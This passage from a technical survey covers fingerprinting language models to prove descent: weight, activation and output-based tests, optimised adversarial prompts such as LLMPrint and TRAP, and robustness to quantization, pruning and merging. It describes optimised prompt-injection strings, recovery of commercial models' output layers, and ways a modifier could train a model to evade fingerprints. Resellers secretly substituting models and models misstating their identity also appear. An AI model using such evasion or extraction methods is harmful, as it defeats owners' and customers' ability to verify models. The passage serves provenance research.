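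Zhang and colleagues reply that Llama-2-7B has low similarity to OpenLLaMA-7B and Amber, two models with the same architecture that were trained from scratch on other data. This shows that a shared architecture is not enough to cause a match, but the objection is about shared data. Their comparison of Llama-2-7B with Llama-3-8B is more relevant, because one company made both and may have reused some data. The similarity was again low, but nobody outside the company knows how much the two datasets overlap.

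AttnDiff reduces the measured similarity between unrelated models by subtracting the response that both prompts in a pair have in common. This more than halved the average similarity, but two unrelated models could still learn the same reaction to a contradiction from the same data.

FuseLLM-7B's developers trained it to combine the output probabilities of Llama-2-7B, OpenLLaMA-7B and MPT-7B. Its weights have a cosine similarity of 0.9997 with Llama-2-7B's and only 0.02 with OpenLLaMA's, so it inherited weights from Llama 2 alone. AttnDiff gives it a similarity of 0.7851 to MPT-7B, but gives Llama-2-7B only 0.2193 to MPT-7B. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that training a model to imitate another's outputs can make it look much like a derivative of that model.

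However, these figures contradict one another. CKA is a cosine, so each score can be converted to an angle. FuseLLM is 5 degrees from Llama-2-7B (a score of 0.9962) and 38 degrees from MPT-7B, so those two models can be at most 43 degrees apart. Their score should therefore be at least 0.73, but the published score is lower. The three scores cannot all come from the same prompts and calculation, so they do not show how much imitation raises similarity.

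A direct test of activation methods would compare models trained on identical data from separate random starting weights, like the two OLMo models of Zhu and colleagues. SeedPrints, by contrast, looks for traces of a model's random starting weights. Until activation methods have passed such a test on large models, a high score is good evidence that two models work alike inside, but weaker evidence that one contains the other's weights. Shared weights are hardest to infer when the models come from the same developer or have the same training data, so an examiner should also compare the weights in those cases.

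### What the examiner needs

An examiner can read weights from the file alone, but activation methods require running the model. That takes software for its architecture, its tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and enough memory for all its weights. At 16 bits per weight, a 7-billion-weight model fits on a good consumer graphics card, but a 70-billion-weight model takes about 140 GB, more than most single cards can hold. If the model has an unusual design, the examiner may also have to run code supplied by the suspected developer.

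AttnDiff processes 120 prompts per model, which takes about five minutes for a 7-billion-weight model on one Nvidia RTX 5090 card. TensorGuard needs 20–30 GB of graphics memory and at least an hour per model. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool and AWM read only weights and finish within about two minutes. The examiner can store the reference model's activations and reuse them, so each new suspect requires only one more run.

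Comparing activations can also be harder when the two models use different tokenizers. FNF correlates curves token by token, and its formula assumes that both models split a text into the same number of tokens, which different tokenizers may not do. REEF avoids this problem because it compares one vector per text.

Finally, an accuser could rig the choice of texts, as with HuRef's tokens. Both sides can agree beforehand on how to select the texts, but publishing the texts themselves would let a modifier train a model to behave differently on them.

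Activation methods can also let the owner of an unreleased reference model keep its weights secret in a dispute. CKA needs only the table K, so the owner can give an examiner that 200-by-200 table of numbers instead of the weights.

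## Can a model be recognised from its outputs alone?

With black-box access, the examiner can do little more than send the suspect model and the reference model the same prompts and compare the replies. Unrelated models also agree often, because they all learn how common phrases continue, so the examiner has to show that the suspect and reference models agree more than unrelated models do.

### Counting agreements on the next token

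*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) compares only the first token of each answer. The prompts are short random texts with no obvious continuation. A prompt like "To be or not to" would be useless because nearly every model continues it with "be". The examiner records each model's most probable next token. If the service draws tokens at random, the examiner repeats the prompt and takes the most frequent one. The similarity μ is the share of prompts on which both models give the same token.

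No fixed value of μ indicates descent, so the examiner also measures how often the suspect model agrees with control models that are known not to be its ancestors. A z-test then checks whether the reference model's lead over each control is larger than chance would explain. For T prompts, the usual formula is

z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2m(1 − m)/T)

where μᵢ is the agreement with control i, and m is the average of μ and μᵢ.

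Suppose the suspect model agrees with the reference model on 420 of 1,000 prompts, and there are three controls.

| Control | Agreements with suspect | z | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 5.59 | 0.00000001 | 0.017 |
| B | 350 | 3.22 | 0.0006 | 0.025 |
| C | 380 | 1.83 | 0.034 | 0.050 |

The limits come from the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which keeps the chance of any false result across all the tests at 5% or less. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05. All three are below their limits, so the test indicates descent. In practice the outcome usually depends on the closest control. If control C had agreed on 390 prompts, its p-value would have been 0.086 and the test would not have indicated descent.

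Nikolić and colleagues tried the method on two collections from Hugging Face. Bench-A has 100 derivatives of 10 base models with 1 to 4 billion weights, and Bench-B has 383 derivatives of 57 smaller base models. The examiner did not know which parent to suspect, so every base model in the collection was a candidate. In the table, precision is the share of reported parents that are correct, and recall is the detection rate.

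| Prompts | Bench-A precision | Bench-A recall | Bench-B precision | Bench-B recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

With 1,000 prompts, the Bench-B figures correspond to about 260 correct parents and 17 wrong ones. When the examiner already suspected a particular parent, precision was close to 100%.

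More prompts raise recall but lower precision, which is unusual for a statistical test. In the example, a lead of 420 to 390 was not significant. The same proportions over 3,000 prompts give a p-value of 0.009, and the test would report descent. The test only shows that the suspect model agrees with one model more than with the others. Given enough prompts, some model will nearly always have a significant lead in agreement, perhaps only because its training data were similar. The 5% limit is therefore not a false positive rate for independent models, unlike in the permutation test of Zhu and colleagues. Even with 3,000 prompts, the true parent had the highest agreement for only 93% of derivatives in Bench-A and 89% in Bench-B.

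The choice of controls matters even more. With four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% on Bench-A and below 10% on Bench-B, which includes specialised models for medicine and programming. The outputs of two medical models may agree far more than those of a medical and a general model, so the controls have to include models of the same kind as the one being tested.

An examiner can use fewer queries by choosing prompts that known models answer differently. Nikolić and colleagues generated 64 candidates for each prompt and kept the one on which the known models' answers varied most. With these prompts, agreement between the two most similar base models in Bench-B fell from 64% to 16%, and about 250 of them gave the same recall as 1,000 random prompts.

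### Prompts made for one model

An examiner who has the reference model's weights can construct prompts that should elicit a particular response only from that model and its derivatives. Two methods from 2024 introduced this idea for language models. TRAP combines a request for a random number with a string of meaningless tokens, optimised to make the reference model give a number chosen in advance. ProFLingo adds an optimised string to simple questions to make the reference model give a particular wrong answer.

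TRAP has done poorly in later comparisons, including the one on LeaFBench. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested it with Llama-3-8B as the reference model. TRAP recognised 60% of the derivatives with further training, but also flagged 50% of models from other families. That false positive rate is hard to reconcile with TRAP's design, since a model that picked three-digit numbers at random, all equally likely, would hit the target about once in 1,000 tries. The test setup may partly explain the high rate.

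Their own method, LLMPrint, asks less of each prompt and uses 300 of them. For each prompt it picks two words from one category, such as "cat" and "dog". The prompt consists of the instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary" and 20 further tokens. A search algorithm replaces these tokens one by one to minimise

−log s(z₁ − z₂) + α|z₁ − z₂| + β max(0, log Σ exp(zₖ) − z₁)

Here z₁ and z₂ are the reference model's scores for the two words, s(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), and the sum covers all other tokens. The first term favours a higher score for the first word than for the second, and the second term penalises a large gap between the two scores in either direction. The third keeps other tokens from crowding out the pair.

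Hu and colleagues set α to 0.5. At that value, the first two terms together are smallest when the two scores are equal, so the search pushes every prompt towards a tie. Small details of the weights then determine which word scores slightly higher. Derivatives largely keep these details, while unrelated models do not share them.

Each prompt yields one bit, depending on which of the two words the model favours. If the service returns probabilities, the examiner can read the bit directly. Otherwise the examiner sends each prompt 100 times and counts the first words of the answers, which takes 30,000 requests per suspect model. The examiner classes the suspect as a descendant if its share of matching bits exceeds the average for 13 unrelated models by at least 1.64 standard deviations.

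The following detection rates come from 463 models with further training and 230 quantized models, all made from five base models.

| Base model | Further training, with probabilities | Quantized, with probabilities | Further training, text only | Quantized, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.956 | 0.875 | 0.944 | 0.833 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.903 | 0.906 | 0.893 | 0.984 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.958 | 0.957 | 0.938 | 0.812 |
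| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.951 | 0.952 | 0.961 | 0.889 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.967 | 0.900 | 0.867 | 0.900 |

Quantization usually changes a model less than further training does, yet LLMPrint missed a larger share of the quantized Llama models. Rounding errors can change which of two nearly tied tokens a model picks, which may explain some of the misses. The sample had only 24 quantized Llama models, so each miss raises the miss rate by about four percentage points. Among the models with further training, the missed ones had often lost much of their general ability. The missed models derived from Mistral scored about 20 percentage points lower than their parent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

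The false positive rate never exceeded 1.5%. However, the unrelated models in each test were derivatives of the other four base models, so the several hundred suspects amount to only a few independent comparisons. On average, the fingerprints of derivatives differed from the base model's in 40% of the bits, and those of unrelated models in 86%. The 86% figure is puzzling because two models that chose independently between two equally likely words would differ in about 50%. Until someone explains why unrelated models so often favour the opposite word, it is uncertain whether the gap would be as wide for other families.

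Constructing the 300 prompts takes about 60 hours on a workstation graphics card, but the owner only has to do it once. Checking a suspect model takes 14 seconds with probabilities and 28 minutes without them. In all these results, the people who modified the models were not trying to avoid detection. Someone who knew the prompts could train the model to reverse its preferences.

### What full token probabilities add

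If a service returns the probability of every token in the vocabulary, the examiner can test for a property of the output matrix itself. Let W be that matrix, with one row per token, and let h be the last vector the model computes for a prompt. The scores for all tokens are Wh, and softmax turns them into probabilities p with

log p = Wh − c

where c is the same number for every token. Subtracting the average of log p over the vocabulary removes c. What remains is always a combination of the columns of W, after the same subtraction. LLaMA-2-7B has 32,000 tokens and 4,096 columns, so its answers lie in a subspace of at most 4,096 dimensions within a space of 32,000.

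For example, if a model has three tokens and a single column, (2, 1, −3), every answer it can give is a multiple of that column once centered. If a suspect model returns (4, 2, −6), the answer fits exactly. If it returns (1, −3, 2), the closest multiple is (−1, −0.5, 1.5), and the difference between the two is 87% as long as the answer.

If a derivative keeps the original model's output matrix, its lists of token scores leave no remainder when fitted to that matrix, however much its other layers have changed. For LLaMA-2-7B, a random list of scores would leave a remainder of about √(1 − 4,096/32,000), or 93%, of its length. Lists from independent models are not random, because all models give most tokens very low scores in most contexts, so the examiner would have to measure the remainder they leave. Fine-tuning that changes the output matrix slightly should produce a small remainder.

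Checking whether a model's outputs lie in the subspace defined by a known model's output matrix, W, comes closer to comparing weights than the other output tests do. Rotating the coordinates shared by the model's layers changes W but leaves the outputs, and therefore the subspace, unchanged. A student model that starts from its own random weights has its own output matrix, so its outputs come close to the teacher's subspace only if it closely reproduces the teacher's full probabilities. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and others used the same linear structure to recover the output layers of some commercial models through their interfaces.

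Few services return scores for every token, and the top 20 are too few to test whether the full list lies in the subspace. The vector h has 4,096 adjustable coordinates, so almost any 20 scores fit some choice of h. LLMPrint can work with the top 20 because it compares two words that the prompt has made likely. It recognised 20 of the 24 quantized Llama models with only the top 20 probabilities, and 21 with the full list.

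### Style, and why it is contagious

A classifier trained on many texts from known models can often identify which of them wrote a longer answer by its word choice, formatting and sentence structure. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, found model-specific traces even in distilled models and in low-rank adaptations of the same base model. Altering the wording weakened the traces but did not remove them.

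Such fine distinctions do not necessarily help establish descent, because a classifier that separates two adaptations of one model relies on features that change with adaptation, while an examiner needs features that stay the same. Hu and colleagues tested LLMmap, which identifies models from their replies to a handful of hand-written questions. It recognised 79% of the Llama-3-8B derivatives that had been trained further, with a false positive rate of 8%, and 33% of the quantized ones, with a false positive rate of 56%.

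Style also depends on the conversation. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) studied resellers who offer access to an expensive model but may secretly switch to a cheaper one after a few turns. The customer's software resends the whole conversation with each message, so the later turns cost the most. In Tian's eight-turn conversations, switching after turn 4 cut the bill by 52–61%.

Tian trained classifiers on conversations in which a single model wrote every reply. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash replaced Claude Sonnet 5.5, the neural classifier detected the substitution in 97% of cases if DeepSeek had written the earlier replies itself, but in 72% if it was continuing a conversation that Sonnet had begun. When the replacement was Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model from the same company as Sonnet, detection fell from 87% to 54%. On average, continuing another model's conversation multiplied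 the classifier's odds for the earlier model by about 680.

The substitute could have been responding to the content of the earlier turns or to their style. To separate the two, Tian kept the user's next message the same and had other models rewrite the earlier replies. Restating them in another model's words removed much of the effect. Rewriting them in the style of a third model shifted the substitute's next reply towards that model instead. Only 1.3% of DeepSeek's eight-word sequences occurred in the earlier text, so the substitute was not simply copying phrases. The effect was still measurable six turns after the switch.

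Training the classifier on switched conversations raised detection from 72% to 83% for DeepSeek and from 54% to 62% for Haiku, but detection stayed at 55% for MiniMax M3, a substitute that the classifier had not seen in training.

Short test questions avoid this camouflage but cause false alarms. Tian asked models for random digits, numbers and coin flips, and detected every substitute using a threshold set from new conversations. But genuine models also answered differently in long conversations. Asked for a random digit, Gemma-3-27B chose 3 in 94% of new conversations and 7 in 77% of long ones. A test based on its answers in new conversations flagged it every time. Model Equality Testing, which compares the distributions of two sets of answers, wrongly rejected each of nine genuine models in at least 55% of trials.

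Tian's remedy, called LINEUP, gives the official model and the reseller the same conversation history. At each turn, the auditor sends the conversation so far to the official model four times and ranks the reseller's reply among the four official ones. If the reseller is honest, every rank is equally likely, as in the permutation test. An honest reply still ranks last in one turn out of five on average, so LINEUP combines the results of several turns using Fisher's method. After four turns, it detected 81% of substitutions in two commercial models, with a false positive rate of 5.6%. The 16 calls to the official model cost about $0.45 for Sonnet.

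LINEUP tests whether a service is running exactly the claimed model, which is narrower than testing whether the service's model is derived from it. A fine-tuned derivative's outputs may differ enough from its parent's that LINEUP would count it as a substitute. An examiner looking for derivatives can still follow LINEUP's precaution of comparing replies only when both models have received the same conversation.

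### Llama3-V and GLM 5.2

A single shared peculiarity can sometimes be stronger evidence than a similarity score. In 2024, the developers of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an image and text model, found that another model, Llama3-V, could read the Tsinghua bamboo slips, Chinese manuscripts more than 2,000 years old. The developers had scanned and labelled the characters themselves and had not published the data. Llama3-V also misread many of the characters in the same way as their model.

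Shared errors are especially informative because a character has one correct reading but many possible wrong ones. If each character has ten equally plausible misreadings, two independent models that both misread the same 50 characters would give the same wrong reading only about five times. Llama3-V could still have learned MiniCPM's errors by training on its answers, but the weights of both models were public, and outsiders reported that Llama3-V's weights ran with MiniCPM's code once they had renamed the matrices.

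The evidence about GLM 5.2, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is much weaker. In some conversations with users, it called itself Claude, the name of Anthropic's models. Claude's weights are not public, so people suspected that Z.ai had trained GLM on Claude's answers. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that it had, citing GLM's strong tendency to identify as Claude.

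Berczi and Kim (2026), in *does distilling claude carry the persona with it*, tested how GLM's behaviour changes when it is told that it is Claude. Without any instructions, GLM gave its own name in all ten runs. When it was told that it was Claude, its share of uncensored answers to politically sensitive questions about China rose from 17% to 85%, and the share of its replies containing phrases like "I want to be direct with you" rose from 12% to 42%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used such phrases in 88% of its replies.

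But GLM's imitation was inaccurate. It wrote "I appreciate" in 61% of replies and used long dashes in 93%, compared with 1% and 0% for the real Claude on the same questions. GLM also lied less often when told that it was Claude, but calling it ChatGPT or a helpful assistant had a similar effect. Berczi and Kim take the behaviour as a sign that the model has learned about Claude, but write that it "is not proof of a distillation". The internet contains many texts by and about Claude, and a model can learn from them even if its developer never queries Claude. Even proof of distillation would not show that GLM contains any of Claude's weights.

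Models give the wrong name too often for self-identification to be strong evidence. Of the 50,700 answers from 48 models in ten languages reported in ZenMux's *Data Explorer*, 8.2% named another company's model. Tian found that DeepSeek called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations. *Some models don't identify with their official name* quotes Claude Sonnet 4.6 answering in Chinese that its name is ChatGPT and, to another question, that DeepSeek developed it.

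An operator can also change the name a model gives for itself without retraining it. On 17 July 2026, Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, called itself Claude in four of Berczi and Kim's ten runs. When they repeated the question three days later, it answered "Kimi" every time. They suspect that Moonshot had changed the service.

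## Do fingerprints survive quantization, pruning and merging?

Using only text, LLMPrint missed up to 19% of the quantized models in a family. An examiner who has the weights can expect to do better, because quantization, pruning and merging follow simple rules that let the examiner calculate roughly how much each one changes the weights.

### Rounding weights

Suppose the weights of a matrix follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a modifier rounds them to sixteen values spaced 0.4σ apart. These values cover the range from −3.2σ to 3.2σ, which leaves out only about one weight in 700. The rounding errors spread evenly between −0.2σ and 0.2σ, so their standard deviation is

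0.4σ / √12 ≈ 0.115σ

The rounding errors are almost unrelated to the direction of the weights, so the formula for unrelated changes applies with r = 0.115 and gives a cosine of 0.993. With a suitable spacing, coarser rounding lowers the cosine only slightly further, to 0.98 at 3 bits and 0.94 at 2 bits. Even if the modifier kept only the sign of each weight, the cosine would be √(2/π), or 0.80, while the independent models that Thakur and Khoury compared scored 0.09 and 0.16.

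Bin Adil and Aamir measured 0.998 for 4-bit Mistral-7B. This is higher than 0.993, probably because the GGUF format fits a scale to each small block of weights and stores some matrices more precisely. Their tool downloads only the blocks that contain the sampled positions, 149 MB of the 4.4 GB file, and converts the packed 4-bit numbers back into ordinary weights.

Rounding should barely affect the other weight-based fingerprints either. It raises the standard deviation of each matrix by about 0.7%, so the profile of standard deviations across the layers keeps its shape. For singular values, Zhang and colleagues, who developed SELF, cite Weyl's inequality, by which no singular value can shift by more than the largest singular value of the change. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix whose weights have standard deviation σ, the largest singular value of the rounding errors is about 15σ. The largest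 singular value of a random matrix with the same size and standard deviation is about 128σ, and those of trained matrices are usually larger.

SELF's distance between Llama2-7B and its 4-bit version was 0.0156, far below the threshold of 24. However, the 8-bit version had the same distance, and the distances for the two quantized versions of Qwen2.5-7B also matched to four decimals. Rounding errors at 4 bits are about 16 times as large as at 8 bits, so the distances should differ. Perhaps the software read the same unrounded weights in both cases, so the GGUF measurement is better evidence.

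No published test of a passive method appears to go below 4 bits. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), for example, tests 8 and 4 bits. The arithmetic suggests that a 2-bit model would remain recognisable, but developers often retrain a model after rounding it that coarsely. Some low-bit quantization methods also rotate the weights first to spread out unusually large values, and a plain cosine comparison would miss the copy unless the examiner reversed the rotation.

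### Setting weights to zero

In unstructured pruning, the new matrix W′ equals W wherever a weight survives and is zero elsewhere. The sum of products in the cosine formula is then ‖W′‖², which gives

cos(W, W′) = ‖W′‖ / ‖W‖

The cosine is thus the square root of the share of squared length that remains. If the weights follow a bell curve, the half closest to zero contributes 7% of the squared length, so removing it leaves a cosine of √0.93, or 0.96. Removing a random half leaves √0.5, or 0.71.

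| Share of weights removed | Cosine, smallest removed | Cosine, random removal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| 70% | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.32 |

Pruning methods mostly remove small weights, because removing them does the least damage. Zhang and colleagues report cosines of 0.956 to 0.962 for three pruned versions of Llama2-7B, as the formula predicts if about half the weights are gone. SELF's distances for the same models were 2.8 to 3.1.

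Wang and colleagues, who developed GhostSpec, tested two versions of LLaMA-2-7B that had been pruned by 50% and 70% and then retrained. The cosine similarities between their weights and the original weights were 0.906 and 0.783. Pruning alone would leave 0.96 and 0.89, so retraining seems to have lowered the similarity by about as much as pruning did. GhostSpec gave scores of 0.973 and 0.965, close to its maximum of 0.976 and well above its threshold of 0.85. REEF, which compares activations, gave scores above 0.99 for both.

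One of their results, a cosine of 0.998 between Mistral-7B and a derivative whose name indicates 50% pruning, does not fit the formula. If the cosine covers the whole model, a few large weights that pruning does not change, such as the normalisation weights, may dominate it.

There seem to be no tests of pruning above 70%. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which performance fell rapidly once pruning removed more than about 60% of individual weights, or 35% of the model when whole units were removed. Anyone who prunes further has to retrain the model extensively to keep it useful, and the table above can't be used to predict the result.

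### Removing units and layers

Structured pruning can make a direct comparison of weights fail even when it leaves the remaining weights unchanged, because it shifts their positions. Suppose three hidden units have the rows (2, 1), (−1, 2) and (4, 2), and a modifier deletes the first. The second row moves to first place and the third to second, so a comparison by position pairs (2, 1) with (−1, 2), and (−1, 2) with (4, 2). The cosine is 0 for both pairs, although two of the three units are intact.

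Deleting a layer shifts all later layers in the same way. Deleting some of the shared coordinates changes the width of nearly every matrix in the model, and cosine similarity is undefined for matrices of different shapes. Invariants only partly solve this problem, because deleting coordinates also removes the corresponding rows and columns of the product W_oW_v, which can lower its singular values but cannot raise them. Rescaling corrects for a uniform drop, but not for a change in the shape of the spectrum.

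The usual test case is Sheared-LLaMA, a pruned version of Llama-2-7B that comes in two sizes. The 1.3B model keeps 24 of the 32 layers and 2,048 of the 4,096 hidden dimensions. The 2.7B model keeps all 32 layers and 2,560 hidden dimensions. Each size is available as pruned, after further training, and after fine-tuning on conversations.

SELF's distances for the 2.7B models were between 9.8 and 11.1. The 1.3B model was at 23.3 directly after pruning, just inside the threshold, and at 16.8 after further training, which may have partly restored the spectrum that pruning had distorted. All of these distances were below the 34.5 measured for Mistral-7B, the closest independent model in the comparison. But Zhang and colleagues set the threshold after measuring both derived and independent models, and a slightly more heavily pruned model could fall outside it.

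GhostSpec also came close to its threshold with the 1.3B model. Its score of 0.889 corresponds to a distance between spectra that is 83% of the maximum allowed.

Missing layers are easier to handle than missing coordinates, because the examiner can search for matching layers. Zhu and colleagues did this for Llama 3.2 by testing every pair of blocks. Wang and colleagues tested how much the alignment matters on seven models with a different number of layers from Llama-2-7B. With their alignment algorithm, one of GhostSpec's two scores was 0.655 higher on average for derivatives than for unrelated models. Pairing layers by relative depth reduced this gap to 0.457, and comparing only the first layers of each model reduced it to 0.322.

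### Blending models

The effect of merging depends mainly on whether the parents are already related. Consider a blend in which the reference model W₁ has a share α:

W = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂

If W₁ and W₂ are fine-tuned versions of the same base B, the blend contains all of B plus a scaled-down copy of each model's changes. If W₁ and W₂ are unrelated, the blend's cosine with W₁ is α / √(α² + (1 − α)²). The table assumes that each fine-tuning change is 10% as large as the base and that the two changes are unrelated.

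| Share of the reference model | Cosine, two derivatives of one base | Cosine, two unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.998 | 0.71 |
| 20% | 0.994 | 0.24 |
| 5% | 0.991 | 0.05 |
| 0% | 0.990 | 0 |

A merge of models that share a base is easy to trace to that base, but cosine similarity is little help in identifying which models were merged. A model that contributed nothing to the merge scores almost as high as one that contributed 5%. When the merged models are unrelated, the cosine does depend on each model's share. Such merges are rare because units at the same position have different functions in the two models, and averaging them destroys both functions.

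The standard test for merging is EvoLLM-JP, a Japanese mathematics model that merges shisa-gamma-7b-v1, WizardMath-7B-1.1 and Abel-7B-002, all fine-tuned from Mistral-7B. Its cosine with each parent is about 0.999, as expected from the arithmetic. SELF's distances to the three parents are 2.11, 2.15 and 2.19. *AttnDiff* reports REEF scores between 0.94 and 0.96, but ProFLingo's optimised prompts obtain the expected wrong answer only 28–40% of the time.

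None of these tests includes a Mistral derivative that was left out of the merge. Such a model would probably score about as high as the true parents, so the results are less informative than they look. Merging mixes the parents' weights, but FNF analyses activations, and the merged model's activations are not a linear mixture of the parents' activations. This weakens Liu and colleagues' argument that FNF can separate the parents' contributions because merging and FNF's component analysis both deal with linear mixtures.

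To recover the shares, Bin Adil and Aamir first subtract the common base. Suppose the base is B = (10, 10), the parents are W₁ = (11, 10) and W₂ = (10, 12), and the blend is (10.3, 11.4). The blend has a cosine similarity above 0.99 with both parents. After subtraction, the parents' changes are (1, 0) and (0, 2), and the blend's change is (0.3, 1.4), so the shares must be 30% and 70%. With real models, the tool estimates the shares by a least-squares fit to the weights it samples. This works because separate fine-tuning runs tend to change the weights in nearly perpendicular directions.

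The method was tested on merges with published recipes. One merge used slerp, which interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line and can give each layer a different mixture of the parent models. The recovered mixture across the layers had a correlation of 0.999 with the published one. Another merge used a technique that randomly drops part of each parent's changes and resolves sign conflicts, and the recovered shares were within 0.011 of the recipe.

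The decomposition has to consider the right candidates, and it can mistake an ordinary fine-tuned model for a merge. To avoid this, the tool measures the fraction of the error left by the best single parent that disappears when it adds the other candidates. This fraction is near 1 for an exact merge, but about 0.4 for a merge that was later fine-tuned. A model that isn't a merge can reach 0.25 by chance. The tool reports a merge only at 0.30 or above, which leaves a narrow margin.

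It also does not accept merges that change the number of layers. GhostSpec can at least recognise the base model in such cases. It scored Chunky-Lemon-Cookie-11B, an expanded model derived from Mistral-7B, at 0.976.

Black-box methods work better on merged models when the owner knows both parents. *SRAF* (2025) describes prompts optimised for Llama-2-7B and tested on eight kinds of merge with WizardMath-7B. Prompts optimised on both parents succeeded 84% of the time on one merge. An owner rarely knows the other parent in advance, but also optimising on a pruned derivative improved results without that knowledge, especially on merges that drop some of the parents' weight changes.

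There is little evidence on merges in which the reference model has only a small share. LeaFBench contains one, dot-v2.7, which includes weights from TinyLlama. SELF, HuRef and REEF all failed to link it to TinyLlama, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to TinyLlama's minimal share. Most of the weights presumably come from models unrelated to TinyLlama, since a blend made entirely from its relatives would still resemble it.

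No study appears to have tested a passive method while gradually lowering the original model's share of the merge. Even for planted marks, *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) considers only shares of at least 50%, on the grounds that a lower share would make the merged model less useful. That reason is weak for these merges, because the other parent was a working version of the same Llama model.

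The matching test of Zhu and colleagues might detect a reference model even when it makes up only a small share of a blend of unrelated models. In LLaMA-2-7B, each row of U has 4,096 weights, so the best accidental match among 11,008 units should have a cosine similarity of about 0.06. If the reference model's share is 10%, a unit's true counterpart has a similarity of about 0.11 and is nearly always the best match. At 5%, the test would still match roughly a third of the units correctly, which is enough for a very small p-value. These estimates, which nobody seems to have tested, assume that weights behave like random numbers.

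### Trajectory fingerprints

The most direct comparison across all three operations appears in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, from October 2026. The paper also introduces a method of its own, TrFP, which measures how far each layer moves a text's activation vector. Let h₀ be the vector of the text's last token before the first layer, and hₗ the vector after layer l. For every text and layer, TrFP records three numbers:

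- the size of the layer's update relative to the vector it received, ρ = ‖hₗ − hₗ₋₁‖ / ‖hₗ₋₁‖
- the difference between this ρ and that of the previous layer (0 for the first layer)
- the total distance travelled so far, ‖hₗ − h₀‖

For example, if a text's vector moves from (3, 4) to (3, 0) in the first layer and then to (6, 0) in the second, the three numbers are 0.8, 0 and 4 for the first layer and 1.0, 0.2 and 5 for the second. All three depend only on lengths, so reordering or rotating the shared coordinates does not change them.

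The method then subtracts each layer's average over all texts and divides by the overall spread. This leaves the differences between texts, which should be more specific to a model than its layers' average behaviour. To compare two models, the method computes the cosine between their three numbers for each text and layer, then averages the results. If the models differ in depth, it pairs layers at the same relative depth. With 200 texts, the fingerprint of a 32-layer model contains 19,200 numbers.

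The main test used seven model families, with 98 pairs of related models and 672 pairs of unrelated models. At a threshold of 0.5, TrFP classified every pair correctly. The table compares it with five other methods. PCS is the plain cosine similarity between weights, and ICS is HuRef's invariant comparison. CREF is an activation method that records responses along directions associated with ten concepts.

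| Method | GPTQ quantization, 3 models | Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, 3 states | EvoLLM-JP, 3 parents | Average of unrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Not tested | 0.02 | 0.999 | 0.034 |
| ICS | 0.007–0.999 | 0.29–0.45 | 0.93–0.95 | 0.003 |
| REEF | 0.73–0.85 | 0.42–0.67 | 0.89–0.93 | 0.728 |
| CREF | 0.74–0.91 | 0.69–0.94 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.692 |
| AttnDiff | 0.98–0.99 | 0.99 | 0.994–0.997 | 0.751 |
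| TrFP | 0.83–0.92 | 0.88–0.89 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.248 |

GPTQ rounds a matrix column by column, usually to 4 bits, and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the errors. The paper excludes PCS from this test because GPTQ files store weights in a packed form, but an examiner could unpack the weights first, as Bin Adil and Aamir do with GGUF.

ICS scored 0.007 on OLMo-2-7B but 0.98 or more on the other two models. Rounding is an unlikely cause of the low score, since errors of 11.5% in two random matrices would lower the cosine of their product only to about 0.987. A mistake in reading the packed weights is more plausible.

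REEF fails more fundamentally, scoring all three states of the pruned 1.3B model and one of the quantized models below the average unrelated pair. At the threshold of 0.5, it reported every unrelated pair as related. Part of the problem is that the ordinary CKA formula is biased when few texts are used, but correcting this bias was not enough. With the unbiased formula, seven unrelated base models still had an average similarity of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the same architectures with random weights. Training therefore makes unrelated models represent texts more similarly.

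The 0.5 threshold suits TrFP better than it suits the rival methods. ICS is counted as failing on Sheared-LLaMA, but its lowest score there, 0.29, is far above the average of 0.003 for unrelated pairs and also above the 0.12 that independent pairs reached in tests by Zeng and colleagues. A threshold of 0.2 would have caught all the Sheared-LLaMA models. AttnDiff may also separate related from unrelated pairs well at a higher threshold, though its average of 0.751 for unrelated pairs is much higher than the scores below 0.22 in its own paper. The choice of prompts may explain the difference.

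The larger Sheared-LLaMA, with 2.7B parameters, scores 0.91 on TrFP and 0.67 on REEF, but the version fine-tuned on conversations scores 0.9996 and 0.9992. The weight-based scores hardly change between the two. Fine-tuning is unlikely to turn a pruned model back into a near-copy of the original, so the TrFP and REEF tests may have used the wrong file.

TrFP's scores on the other models still make it the most convincing activation method for compressed models so far. Its total-distance measure accounts for most of its resistance to pruning, averaging 0.88 alone on the pruned models, compared with 0.91 for all three measures together. However, pairing layers by relative depth could work poorly if someone deleted several neighbouring layers, because most of the remaining layers would then be compared with the wrong ones. The method can tolerate some misalignment, as it did with Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B,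 which has lost a quarter of its layers.

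## Do fingerprints survive fine-tuning, long continued training and distillation?

Rounding or pruning a model too far ruins it, which limits how much a modifier can change the weights that way. Further training has no such limit, because it can improve a model while moving its weights further and further from the original. Zeng and colleagues ran the broadest test of its effect, trying their method, AWM, on 60 derivatives, ten for each of six kinds of modification. For comparison, they used 90 pairs of independent models, made by pairing ten models of about 7 billion weights with one another and ten of about 13 billion with one another.

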